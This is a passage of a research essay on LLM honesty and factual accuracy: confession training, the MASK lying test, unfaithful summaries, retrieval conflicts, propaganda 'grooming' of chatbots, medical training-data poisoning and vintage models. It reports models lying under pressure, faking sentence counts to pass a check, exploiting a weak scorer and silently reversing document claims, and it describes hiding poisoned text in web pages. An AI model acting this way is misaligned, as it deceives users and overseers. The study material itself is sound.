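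Kalai, Nachum and colleagues developed the proposal further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). When they added the scoring rules to the questions, the newer of the two small models also became the more accurate. Evidently, it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly, and it answered them when wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers also had four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced the errors of all four, but also their accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would penalise the improvement.

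Asking a model the same question several times can expose invented details, which tend to change between answers, but not myths, which the model repeats. A rule to answer only when at least 75 per cent confident also fails if the model is 95 per cent sure that bats are blind. Training with a grader that marks this answer wrong could remove the myth, but the correction would then come from the grader's answer key, not from the model's honesty.

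### Confessions

A model can also earn reward by hiding a failure. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described a way to make it report the failure afterwards. After answering, the model is told to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

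Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. Confessing does not reduce whatever reward the model earned for the bad answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

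In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the weak scorer in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a false one that will convince a judge. The company describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

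Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. A model that repeats a myth it believes has also not noticed its mistake, so it could honestly answer yes if asked whether its answer about bats was accurate.

### Honesty under pressure

MASK, the test by Ren and colleagues, checks whether a model will contradict its own belief when it has a reason to. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

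1. Ask about the fact neutrally, three times, with two further related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
2. Give the model a task, such as writing a press statement, in which a falsehood would be useful.
3. Compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the known answer to measure accuracy.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which studies a later method related to inference-time intervention, lists six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some prompts lead the model to misstate a well-known fact, stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics or continue a draft that already contains false claims. Others ask outright for disinformation, or give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else.

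The lying rates of ten prominent models ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. All ten date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its reply agreed with their classification 83.6 per cent of the time.

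Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to have lower honesty scores (correlation −0.60). Some of that decline may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief cannot count as lying, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Still, there is no sign that scale alone makes models honest.

MASK also partly measures obedience. A user who asks for disinformation is not deceived by getting it, although later readers may be. Because the test treats a model's answers to neutral prompts as its beliefs, it would not detect a model like Lackey's teacher, who would give the textbook answer in a quiz as well as in class.

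Ren and colleagues tried two remedies on older models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. Training the models' internal activity to resemble their activity under an instruction to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Both remedies made the models less likely to contradict answers they had given when nothing was at stake, but neither taught them new facts.

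### What honesty cannot supply

Suppose a model disbelieves 80 out of 100 popular myths. When asked about them, it rejects 60 but repeats the other 20 because users seem to expect it. It believes the remaining 20 myths, but fine-tuning has taught it to give the right answer to 5 of them. The model therefore gives 60 + 5 = 65 right answers. If training made it perfectly honest without changing its beliefs, it would give 80, because it would reject the 20 myths it had been repeating but lose the 5 right answers it had given without believing them.

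Honesty training can't take this model past 80, because it changes how well the model's statements match its beliefs, but not how well those beliefs match the facts. It could further reduce the number of falsehoods if the model believed some of the remaining 20 myths only weakly and learned to say "I don't know" about them. That would help the user and show where the model needs more evidence, but it would not correct the myths.

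### Correcting what the user asked it to report

A model that prioritizes its own view of the truth can also fail at tasks about what somebody else believes. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models statements such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", then asked the model whether the speaker held that belief. The model should say yes, whether or not the belief is true. Models answered correctly 92.1 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, they were correct 80.7 per cent of the time.

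Sometimes the mistake was the model's. When a user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, GPT-4o replied that the user did not believe this, because the two had not won. They had won, but GPT-4o had no record of it.

A misplaced correction in conversation is at least visible. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied models that change a claim while summarising a document, often without telling the reader. In October 2026 they published results for 22 models and training stages. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one reported a claim that models generally accept and the other its opposite. Each document presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. They then measured

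gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees.

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note disputing it. Every model had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 percentage points to a high of 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was near zero for political and moral questions on which models have no firm view. The gap tended to grow with model size, from 7.2 points for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to 26.1 for the 70-billion-weight version. Asking the larger version to reason first widened its gap to 40.7 points.

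Some of these failures were obvious to the reader. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude Sonnet refused to write the summary in 46.6 per cent of cases and reversed the claim in only 1.3 per cent. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, more often reversed the claim without saying so, which would mislead a reader about what the document said. It did this in 6.2 per cent of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9 per cent after preference training, while the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 per cent.

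The researchers also counted changing "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure, though many careful editors would consider that change fair. This kind of softening was the main problem in summaries of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models gave unfaithful summaries of between 37 and 46 per cent of the posts, but outright reversals almost disappeared.

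A silent reversal may correct a false claim, but the summary then misreports the document. A doctor needs to know what a patient reported, even if it makes no medical sense. The habit is also dangerous when the document is right and the model is wrong. A paper that overturns an accepted view contradicts what the model has learned, just as misinformation does. If the model changes the paper's conclusion to fit the old view, the reader never sees the evidence that could have corrected both the reader and the model.

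Safety training explains part of the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety examples from a model's training data, its faithfulness to the sensitive documents improved by 7.5 points after preference training, but its faithfulness to documents with factual or mathematical errors fell slightly. Rebuilding the preference data to favor faithful summaries cut the overall gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

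Instructing models to be faithful and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own was less reliable. It helped most of them but made 5 out of 15 worse. Google's Gemma-3 12B had often reported a false claim accurately and then disputed it in a separate note. Under the instruction, it became 26.3 points less faithful on the socially sensitive documents, partly because it could no longer add the note.

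## Looking things up

A model can answer correctly about the Great Wall without further training if it first reads an accurate page about the Wall. Developers call this retrieval, and all the major commercial chatbots can do it by searching the web. A page can supply facts the model never learned, including those that appeared after its training ended, but it can also supply new falsehoods.

### How a page changes the answer

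A typical system works in four steps:

1. The model, or another program, turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the software copies text from the top few.
3. The software places this text in the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes its answer token by token, computing each probability from the whole prompt, including the pages.

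These steps add a page to the model's input but leave its weights unchanged, so the model computes *P*(answer | question, page) instead of *P*(answer | question). If the next user asks the same question with search turned off, the same weights can produce the myth again.

Suppose a model has learned the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and gives it an 80 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. A search finds a medical page reporting that people who crack their knuckles get arthritis no more often than people who don't. If the model treats such a page as 20 times as likely to appear when the myth is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 4 to 20, a probability of about 17 per cent.

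Now suppose the model gives the truth an 80 per cent chance, and the search finds a page that confidently asserts the myth. If the model gives this page the same weight, a factor of 20, the probability of the truth falls to 17 per cent. But if the page is an anonymous forum post and the model uses a factor of 2, the probability falls only to about 67 per cent. Retrieval therefore helps if the pages are right more often than the model's memory, or if the model gives good pages more weight than bad ones.

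### When memory and a document disagree

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Experts had already answered the questions from scientific evidence and labelled web pages by the answer they supported. The researchers arranged the pages in 920 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect page, and asked models to answer yes or no. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further training on medicine.

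| Model | From memory | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

The right answer was "no" in 73.5 per cent of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored close to what these models scored from memory. When given a correct page, GPT-4o was almost always right. The incorrect page lowered every model's score, but some of that drop came from following the prompt, which told the models to answer from the page.

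A correct page fixed 62 per cent of the answers Meditron3-8B got wrong from memory, and an incorrect page misled it on 32 per cent of those it got right. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correct page fixed only 34 per cent of wrong answers, while an incorrect page misled it on 59 per cent of right ones. Llama also did worse with a correct page than with no page. The pages averaged more than 2,300 words, and both models did best when the text was short, so Llama may have had trouble finding the relevant passage.

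One question was whether mobile phones can cause cancer, and the benchmark's answer is no. Without a page to read, Meditron3-8B gave "no" a probability of 74 per cent and Llama gave it 72 per cent. An incorrect page reduced Meditron's figure to 59 per cent and Llama's to 13 per cent, dividing the odds of "no" by about 2 for Meditron and 17 for Llama. A correct page multiplied Meditron's odds by about 8 but roughly halved Llama's.

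The quality of a page's writing is not always a good guide to its accuracy. In the coffee example, the evidence favours a small benefit, so the page that recommends green coffee for weight loss counts as correct and the page that scoffs at the idea counts as incorrect. A model that had learned to distrust promotional health claims might well choose the incorrect page.

### When documents disagree with each other

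When the prompt contained both the correct page and the incorrect one, GPT-4o was right 94.5 per cent of the time if the correct page came first and 81.1 per cent if it came second. A search engine is more likely to list the correct page first only if it ranks reliable pages higher.

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (September 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues found a similar preference for the first document. Their collection has 5,781 cases in which the supplied documents conflict. In some, one document contains misinformation. In others, one document contains reasoning that reaches a wrong conclusion, or the documents describe different times. In still others, a good answer should report every document, for example because the documents express different opinions or describe different people with the same name.

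To measure each document's influence on a summary, the researchers used a separate small model to compute the summary's probability given every possible subset of the documents. When one name referred to several people or things, the first document accounted for 69 per cent of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. With about three documents per case, an equal share would have been about a third. Shuffling the documents did not help, because whichever one then came first had the most influence.

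Seven models also answered the questions that had a single right answer. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Model | Misinformation | Faulty reasoning | Different times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 44.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6 | 42.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 24.8 | 19.5 |

The misinformation was hard to spot. For many of these cases, GPT-5 had written false evidence in the style of a research abstract, with citations to experiments, so a model could tell little about a document's accuracy from how scholarly it sounded.

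For most types of conflict, a simple classifier reading Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity could distinguish conflicting documents from consistent ones well, at least in the middle and later layers. The model often failed to use this information in its answer. Yang and colleagues then changed the activity while the model wrote, moving it away from its usual pattern when given all the documents together and towards the average of its patterns when given each document alone. This reduced the advantage of the first document and raised accuracy on the questions about different times from 19.5 to 38.7 per cent. The same method barely changed a 20-billion-weight model's score on those questions, which was already 63 per cent.

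Models do better when the difference in reliability is obvious. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, fan fiction and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation. Each document came with a web address. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable source gave slightly different figures, such as an annual budget of $11 billion in the encyclopedia and $9.5 billion in a short story. The prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

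GPT-4o failed to give the reliable source's figure in 10 to 34 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of sources. For o4-mini, a smaller model that reasons before answering, the range was 1 to 7 per cent. Reasoning seems to help because the model can write down which source is better before it chooses a figure. Longer reasoning failed to remove implanted facts. The result here is more encouraging, probably because the model is given both figures and the evidence about who published them.

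The researchers repeated the test with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair. In 24 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not give the Reuters version, and nearly always answered "I don't know" instead. When one article described Colin Powell in a yellow shirt and the other in a pink one, the model said that Reuters was more trustworthy but still declined to choose.

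A careful answer sometimes has to report a disagreement instead of settling it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether models do this. They split a response into single claims, compare each claim with each document, and compute

score = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims.

A lower score is better, because a claim that mentions the disagreement should fit both sides. In 100 reports on contested subjects, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 51 per cent. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered this only to 50 per cent. The measure may be too strict, since a report containing the sentences "one study found a benefit" and "another found none" can be penalised for both, although together they describe the evidence fairly.

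Liu and colleagues also used the method to correct answers. Models chose between a true and a false answer to each TruthfulQA question after reading ten search results. The researchers then showed each model where the results conflicted and asked it to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, while a general instruction to weigh the evidence gave 86.8. On the questions where the method had found conflicts, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models improved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

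Searching turned one correct answer, about chewing gum in Singapore, into a wrong one. According to the benchmark, only importing and selling gum are illegal. The model chose this answer at first, then changed it because several authoritative-looking pages contained the popular misconception that chewing gum is illegal too. Asking a model to rate the sources before answering raised one score from 85.03 to 85.19 per cent, or about one more correct answer in roughly 800 questions.

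### When nothing opposes a false document

A false page is most dangerous when it is the only page on its subject. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this by giving models one unreliable document that answered the question and 15 irrelevant ones. The prompt told the models to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy and to decline to answer if they were unsure. GPT-4o and o3 used the unreliable document more than 99 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it 37 per cent of the time when it came from 4chan and 71 per cent when it was fan fiction.

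The same models could identify the reliable sources when asked. o4-mini usually rejected a bad source when a good one contradicted it, but its error rate rose to at least 96 per cent when the good source was missing. So a model may be able to recognise a bad source and still answer from it. The test is somewhat harsh because it gave credit only for declining to answer. Telling the user that the only available figure comes from a work of fiction would also be useful.

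Summaries had a similar problem. When a good source and a bad source made different claims that didn't conflict, models often included the bad source's claim. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction was "not a factual source" and that it should use the document with caution. Its draft then mentioned grants like those in the story, and its final version named the fictional grant programme.

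These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the documents were artificial. But real search engines can also return only bad sources when reliable ones have published little or nothing on a subject. Researchers call such a subject a data void.

### Websites written for chatbots to find

Propagandists can fill data voids deliberately. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. Meduza (2025) reported that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had concluded that the network's main aim was probably to manipulate AI systems, not to reach human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", and it could work through search results or training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's sites cited in chatbot answers and among Wikipedia's sources. The Wikipedia links matter because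 Wikipedia is also a common standard for checking models' claims.

Audits of how often chatbots repeat such claims have reached very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first widely cited figure in March 2025. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues then tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, including five of NewsGuard's. In July 2026, the think tank Demos examined answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers two models. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit, which appeared in December 2026.

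| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | – | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Known false claims, some of them obscure | 416 | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one organisation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
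| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives, and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Greene and Shapiro's program generated 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news reports, and the five models repeated Kremlin narratives even less often on the questions drawn from news. The Global Disinformation Index chose questions about data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage.

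The audits also count different things. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a false claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Global Disinformation Index's 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral Large did so in 48 per cent, or about a third of all its answers. These shares of all answers are still far too high for questions whose answers are false or contested.

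Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. Only 34 answers cited the Pravda network, almost all in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream sources had not covered, and only four used the links to support the false claim. If the network had influenced the models more generally, they argue, the models should have cited its sites in answers to many kinds of question. But the two explanations overlap, since anyone who invents an event creates a data void. Reliable news outlets do not usually deny a rumour until it has spread.

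For example, Russian state media reported the capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, but according to the Global Disinformation Index, the capture had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. The researchers asked Mistral about the claim eight times. In some answers it stated the capture as fact, but in one it said there was no evidence for it, because the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, had not listed the village among recent Russian gains.

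That answer treated the lack of reports from other sources as evidence. Suppose independent monitors report nine out of ten villages that change hands. The lack of a report is then about ten times as likely if Russia did not take the village as if it did, so it lowers the odds of the claim about tenfold. A model can therefore reject a false report that no page contradicts, if it knows who would have reported the event had it happened. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about an obscure official's finances, because monitors would probably not have covered them even if the claim were true.

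Blocking known propaganda sites is a simpler defence, but it had a limited effect in a small test. When the Global Disinformation Index excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim stayed about the same. Other pages may have copied the claims, but the test was too small to confirm this.

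Some companies also still let chatbots draw on the original outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots gave users access to Russian state media sanctioned by the European Union. An answer that draws on these outlets can still be true, and a reader may need to know what a government claims, but the answer does harm when it leaves out whose claim it is. In the Demos audit, 31 per cent of answers used the Russian organisation's stories without naming the source.

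### False medical text in the training data

A model can also learn from polluted text during training, in which case a user has no link to inspect. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on training data in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They added medical misinformation written by a language model to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the model's answers.

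In a collection of a trillion words, 0.001 per cent is ten million words, which can be a large share of the text about one treatment. If false text about the treatment makes up 0.001 per cent of the collection and accurate text makes up 0.002 per cent, a third of the model's training text on the treatment is false.

The researchers showed that an attacker without access to the developer's computers could hide a fake article in the invisible code of a web page, where a program collecting training text would find it but human visitors would not. One of their examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Standard medical benchmarks did not show which models had learned from the false text.

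To counter this, the researchers checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a "treats" link between a drug and a disease. A program compares the medical relationships stated in an answer with those in the database and flags the ones it cannot confirm. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from the poisoned models, working almost in real time on ordinary computers.

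The check works whatever the model has learned, because the database does not depend on the model's training text. The people who compiled the database decide what counts as correct. The 91.9 per cent figure also leaves out false alarms, and such a program would probably flag a true discovery that nobody had yet entered in the database.

### Whether documents are only more human statements

A critic could object that retrieval only replaces one set of human statements with another. Salvaggio's point about the railway applies here, because the model receives search results as more text. In the knuckles example, medical researchers corrected the falsehood, and the model only had to give their page enough weight.

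But a retrieved document can include information about its source that training tends to remove. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that pretraining mixes documents from many sources in no particular order and usually without labels, so a model learns to tell sources apart mainly by their style. A page found through search comes with an address, and often an author and a date.

Dates can resolve a conflict between two documents that were both correct when written. If one page reports that a bridge is open and a later page reports that it has closed, the model should rely on the later one. A model answering from pretraining alone could give the older answer because more pages repeated it. Models do not yet use dates reliably. The best score on Yang and colleagues' questions about different times was 68 per cent.

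A model that knows where a claim came from can also count how many independent sources support it. All the reports Claude found about Volnoye relied on the same ministry, so they counted as one source, however many sites published them.

Documents can also contain new measurements, such as a river gauge's readings. People design the gauge and publish its readings, but the readings depend on the water's height, not on what most people believe. Retrieval can therefore add the observations that consistency checks lack. If an archive scanned the quarry's accounts after the model's training ended, a search could find them. The model could then work out that the date on the church plaque was wrong, as long as it did not change what it read in the accounts to fit the date it had learned.

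Dates and sources can be forged too. Demos describes propagandists placing false stories on respectable-looking websites so that chatbots will treat them as reliable. A model that relies on an address or a date without checking it is easy to fool this way. A measurement is harder to forge convincingly when other people have recorded related facts. Someone who faked the quarry's opening date would also have to explain why the county's tax records and maps and the quarrymen's wages all began a century later.

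## Errors shared by a whole period: models trained only on old texts

In 1911, no library held the general theory of relativity, because Albert Einstein did not complete it until 1915. Physicists still calculated with Newton's theory, which treats gravity as a force, and nobody had shown that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Neither retrieval nor a vote among experts can correct an error of this kind, because somebody has to draw a conclusion that no author has drawn before.

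### The test that Hassabis proposed

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a way to test whether a language model can correct errors shared by a whole period. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI, Zhang Jiaxin (2026) writes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

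The test doesn't work on an ordinary model, because its training text contains the answer many times over. Some researchers instruct modern models to ignore what they have learned. One prompt quoted in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tells a model that its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. But according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it affects the answer only indirectly. A model told that the year is 1911 might never mention general relativity and still favour the kind of equation that Einstein eventually chose. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead turns famous discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms, though a model might still recognise the discovery.

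A vintage model avoids these problems because developers train it from scratch on text written before a chosen year. If the text really stops in 1911, the model can't produce a correct new theory of gravity from memory.

### Hla's model of physics before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a similar test with an earlier cutoff. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, hoping it would produce ideas from quantum mechanics and from special and general relativity. Hla described observations to the model and asked it which assumption of classical physics must be wrong.

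The model's best-known partial success concerns the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were a continuous wave, a brighter beam should give each electron more energy. In fact a brighter beam releases more electrons, and the energy of each depends on the light's frequency. In 1905 Einstein explained this by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. An electron that absorbs one packet leaves the metal with an energy of at most

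*hf* − *W*,

where *f* is the frequency, *h* is a constant and *W* is the energy needed to escape.

According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's packets, but it leaves out the link between energy and frequency, which explains the measurements. The idea was also not wholly foreign to the training text, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier. Such answers were rare, and in most cases the model failed or imitated its sources' phrasing without connecting the phenomena.

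It also tended to fall back on the ether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by timing light along two perpendicular paths. If each path has length *L* and the Earth moves through the ether at speed *v*, the round trips should take

(2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²) along the motion, and (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) across it,

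where *c* is the speed of light. They found no such difference. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes, many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it become shorter in the direction of travel. If the first path shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), the two times are equal. At the Earth's orbital speed that is a change of only about one part in 200 million.

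A model that imitates pre-1900 physicists well should therefore defend the ether. That defense isn't obviously bad reasoning, because Lorentz's proposal fits the result exactly. Einstein's advantage was that he derived the same shortening from two general principles, without assuming a medium that nobody could detect.

Hla's prompts also gave the model some of what Einstein had to work out for himself. Hla selected the observations that turned out to matter and told the model that an assumption was wrong, whereas a physicist of the time might have blamed the apparatus. One prompt included the thought experiment about a person in a lift that had helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

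Modern knowledge may also have entered during later training. Hla taught the model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on responses from a modern language model, and those responses could contain hints of later discoveries without naming them. Hla was cautious about the results, which do not amount to a rediscovery of either theory.

### Talkie and the 1913 model

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger vintage model that appeared in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That text includes accounts of general relativity, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Its makers suggest testing vintage models on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the patents for the helicopter and for xerography,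 the process behind photocopiers.

So far they have reported on a simpler question, whether vintage models can write programs in Python, a computer language from the 1990s. They showed the models several Python functions as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and all their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus, which Levine and colleagues think suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The decoder is a small step beyond the training text, and vintage models improve at writing Python only slowly as they grow.

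The 1913 model's cutoff is the closest to the one Hassabis suggested. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They have not tested whether it can find general relativity, but they gave it and other vintage models the same school science quiz and asked them about historical events from before their cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the base models for science and the best fine-tuned versions for history. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the science questions.

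| Model | Text ends | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Historical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | – |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions in a children's science quiz. We wouldn't expect such a model to discover relativity, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about what a capable vintage model could do. Some of the modern model's lead comes from the style of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s, the scores of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM rose by about 4 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's fell by 12.

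Vintage models have not grown much since. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models. Newer projects cover other languages. For example, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a model of Classical Chinese with a historical cutoff.

### How later knowledge leaks in

A vintage model is useful for the Einstein test only if its training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. An early version of talkie, which had a 1930 cutoff, named Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The larger version has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

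Luo and colleagues found that their model, TypewriterLM, had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may give the year in which a series began, so if a journal was founded before 1913, volumes printed decades later can pass the filter.

The best programs for turning images of old pages into text are modern AI models, which Levine and colleagues found sometimes insert modern facts. The researchers therefore used older software, which makes many more spelling errors.

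Measured leakage is low. By the looser of two scoring rules, talkie showed knowledge of 0.9 per cent of 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM of at most 0.6 per cent of 1,168. But a model that can recall little about its own period will also recall little of what has leaked, and talkie could correctly describe and date only about a third of the events from before its cutoff. Even a very small leak could spoil the Einstein test, because a textbook on relativity might contain 200,000 tokens, less than a millionth of talkie's training text.

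Keeping modern influence out of fine-tuning is even harder. Levine and colleagues used one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They accepted a training answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1913. However, a modern model wrote the first thousand questions.

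### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model would fail the Einstein test even with perfect data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from given rules, and induction finds a general rule in many examples. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, often from a single case. He argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new basic principles.

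General relativity is the main example because so little evidence pointed to it. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was in Mercury's orbit, which drifted about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted. Astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since similar reasoning about the orbit of Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and adding a planet would have been an easier way to remove it than replacing Newton's theory.

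In Zahavy's account, Einstein started from an imagined experience instead. In Newton's theory, a falling object obeys

inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × *g*,

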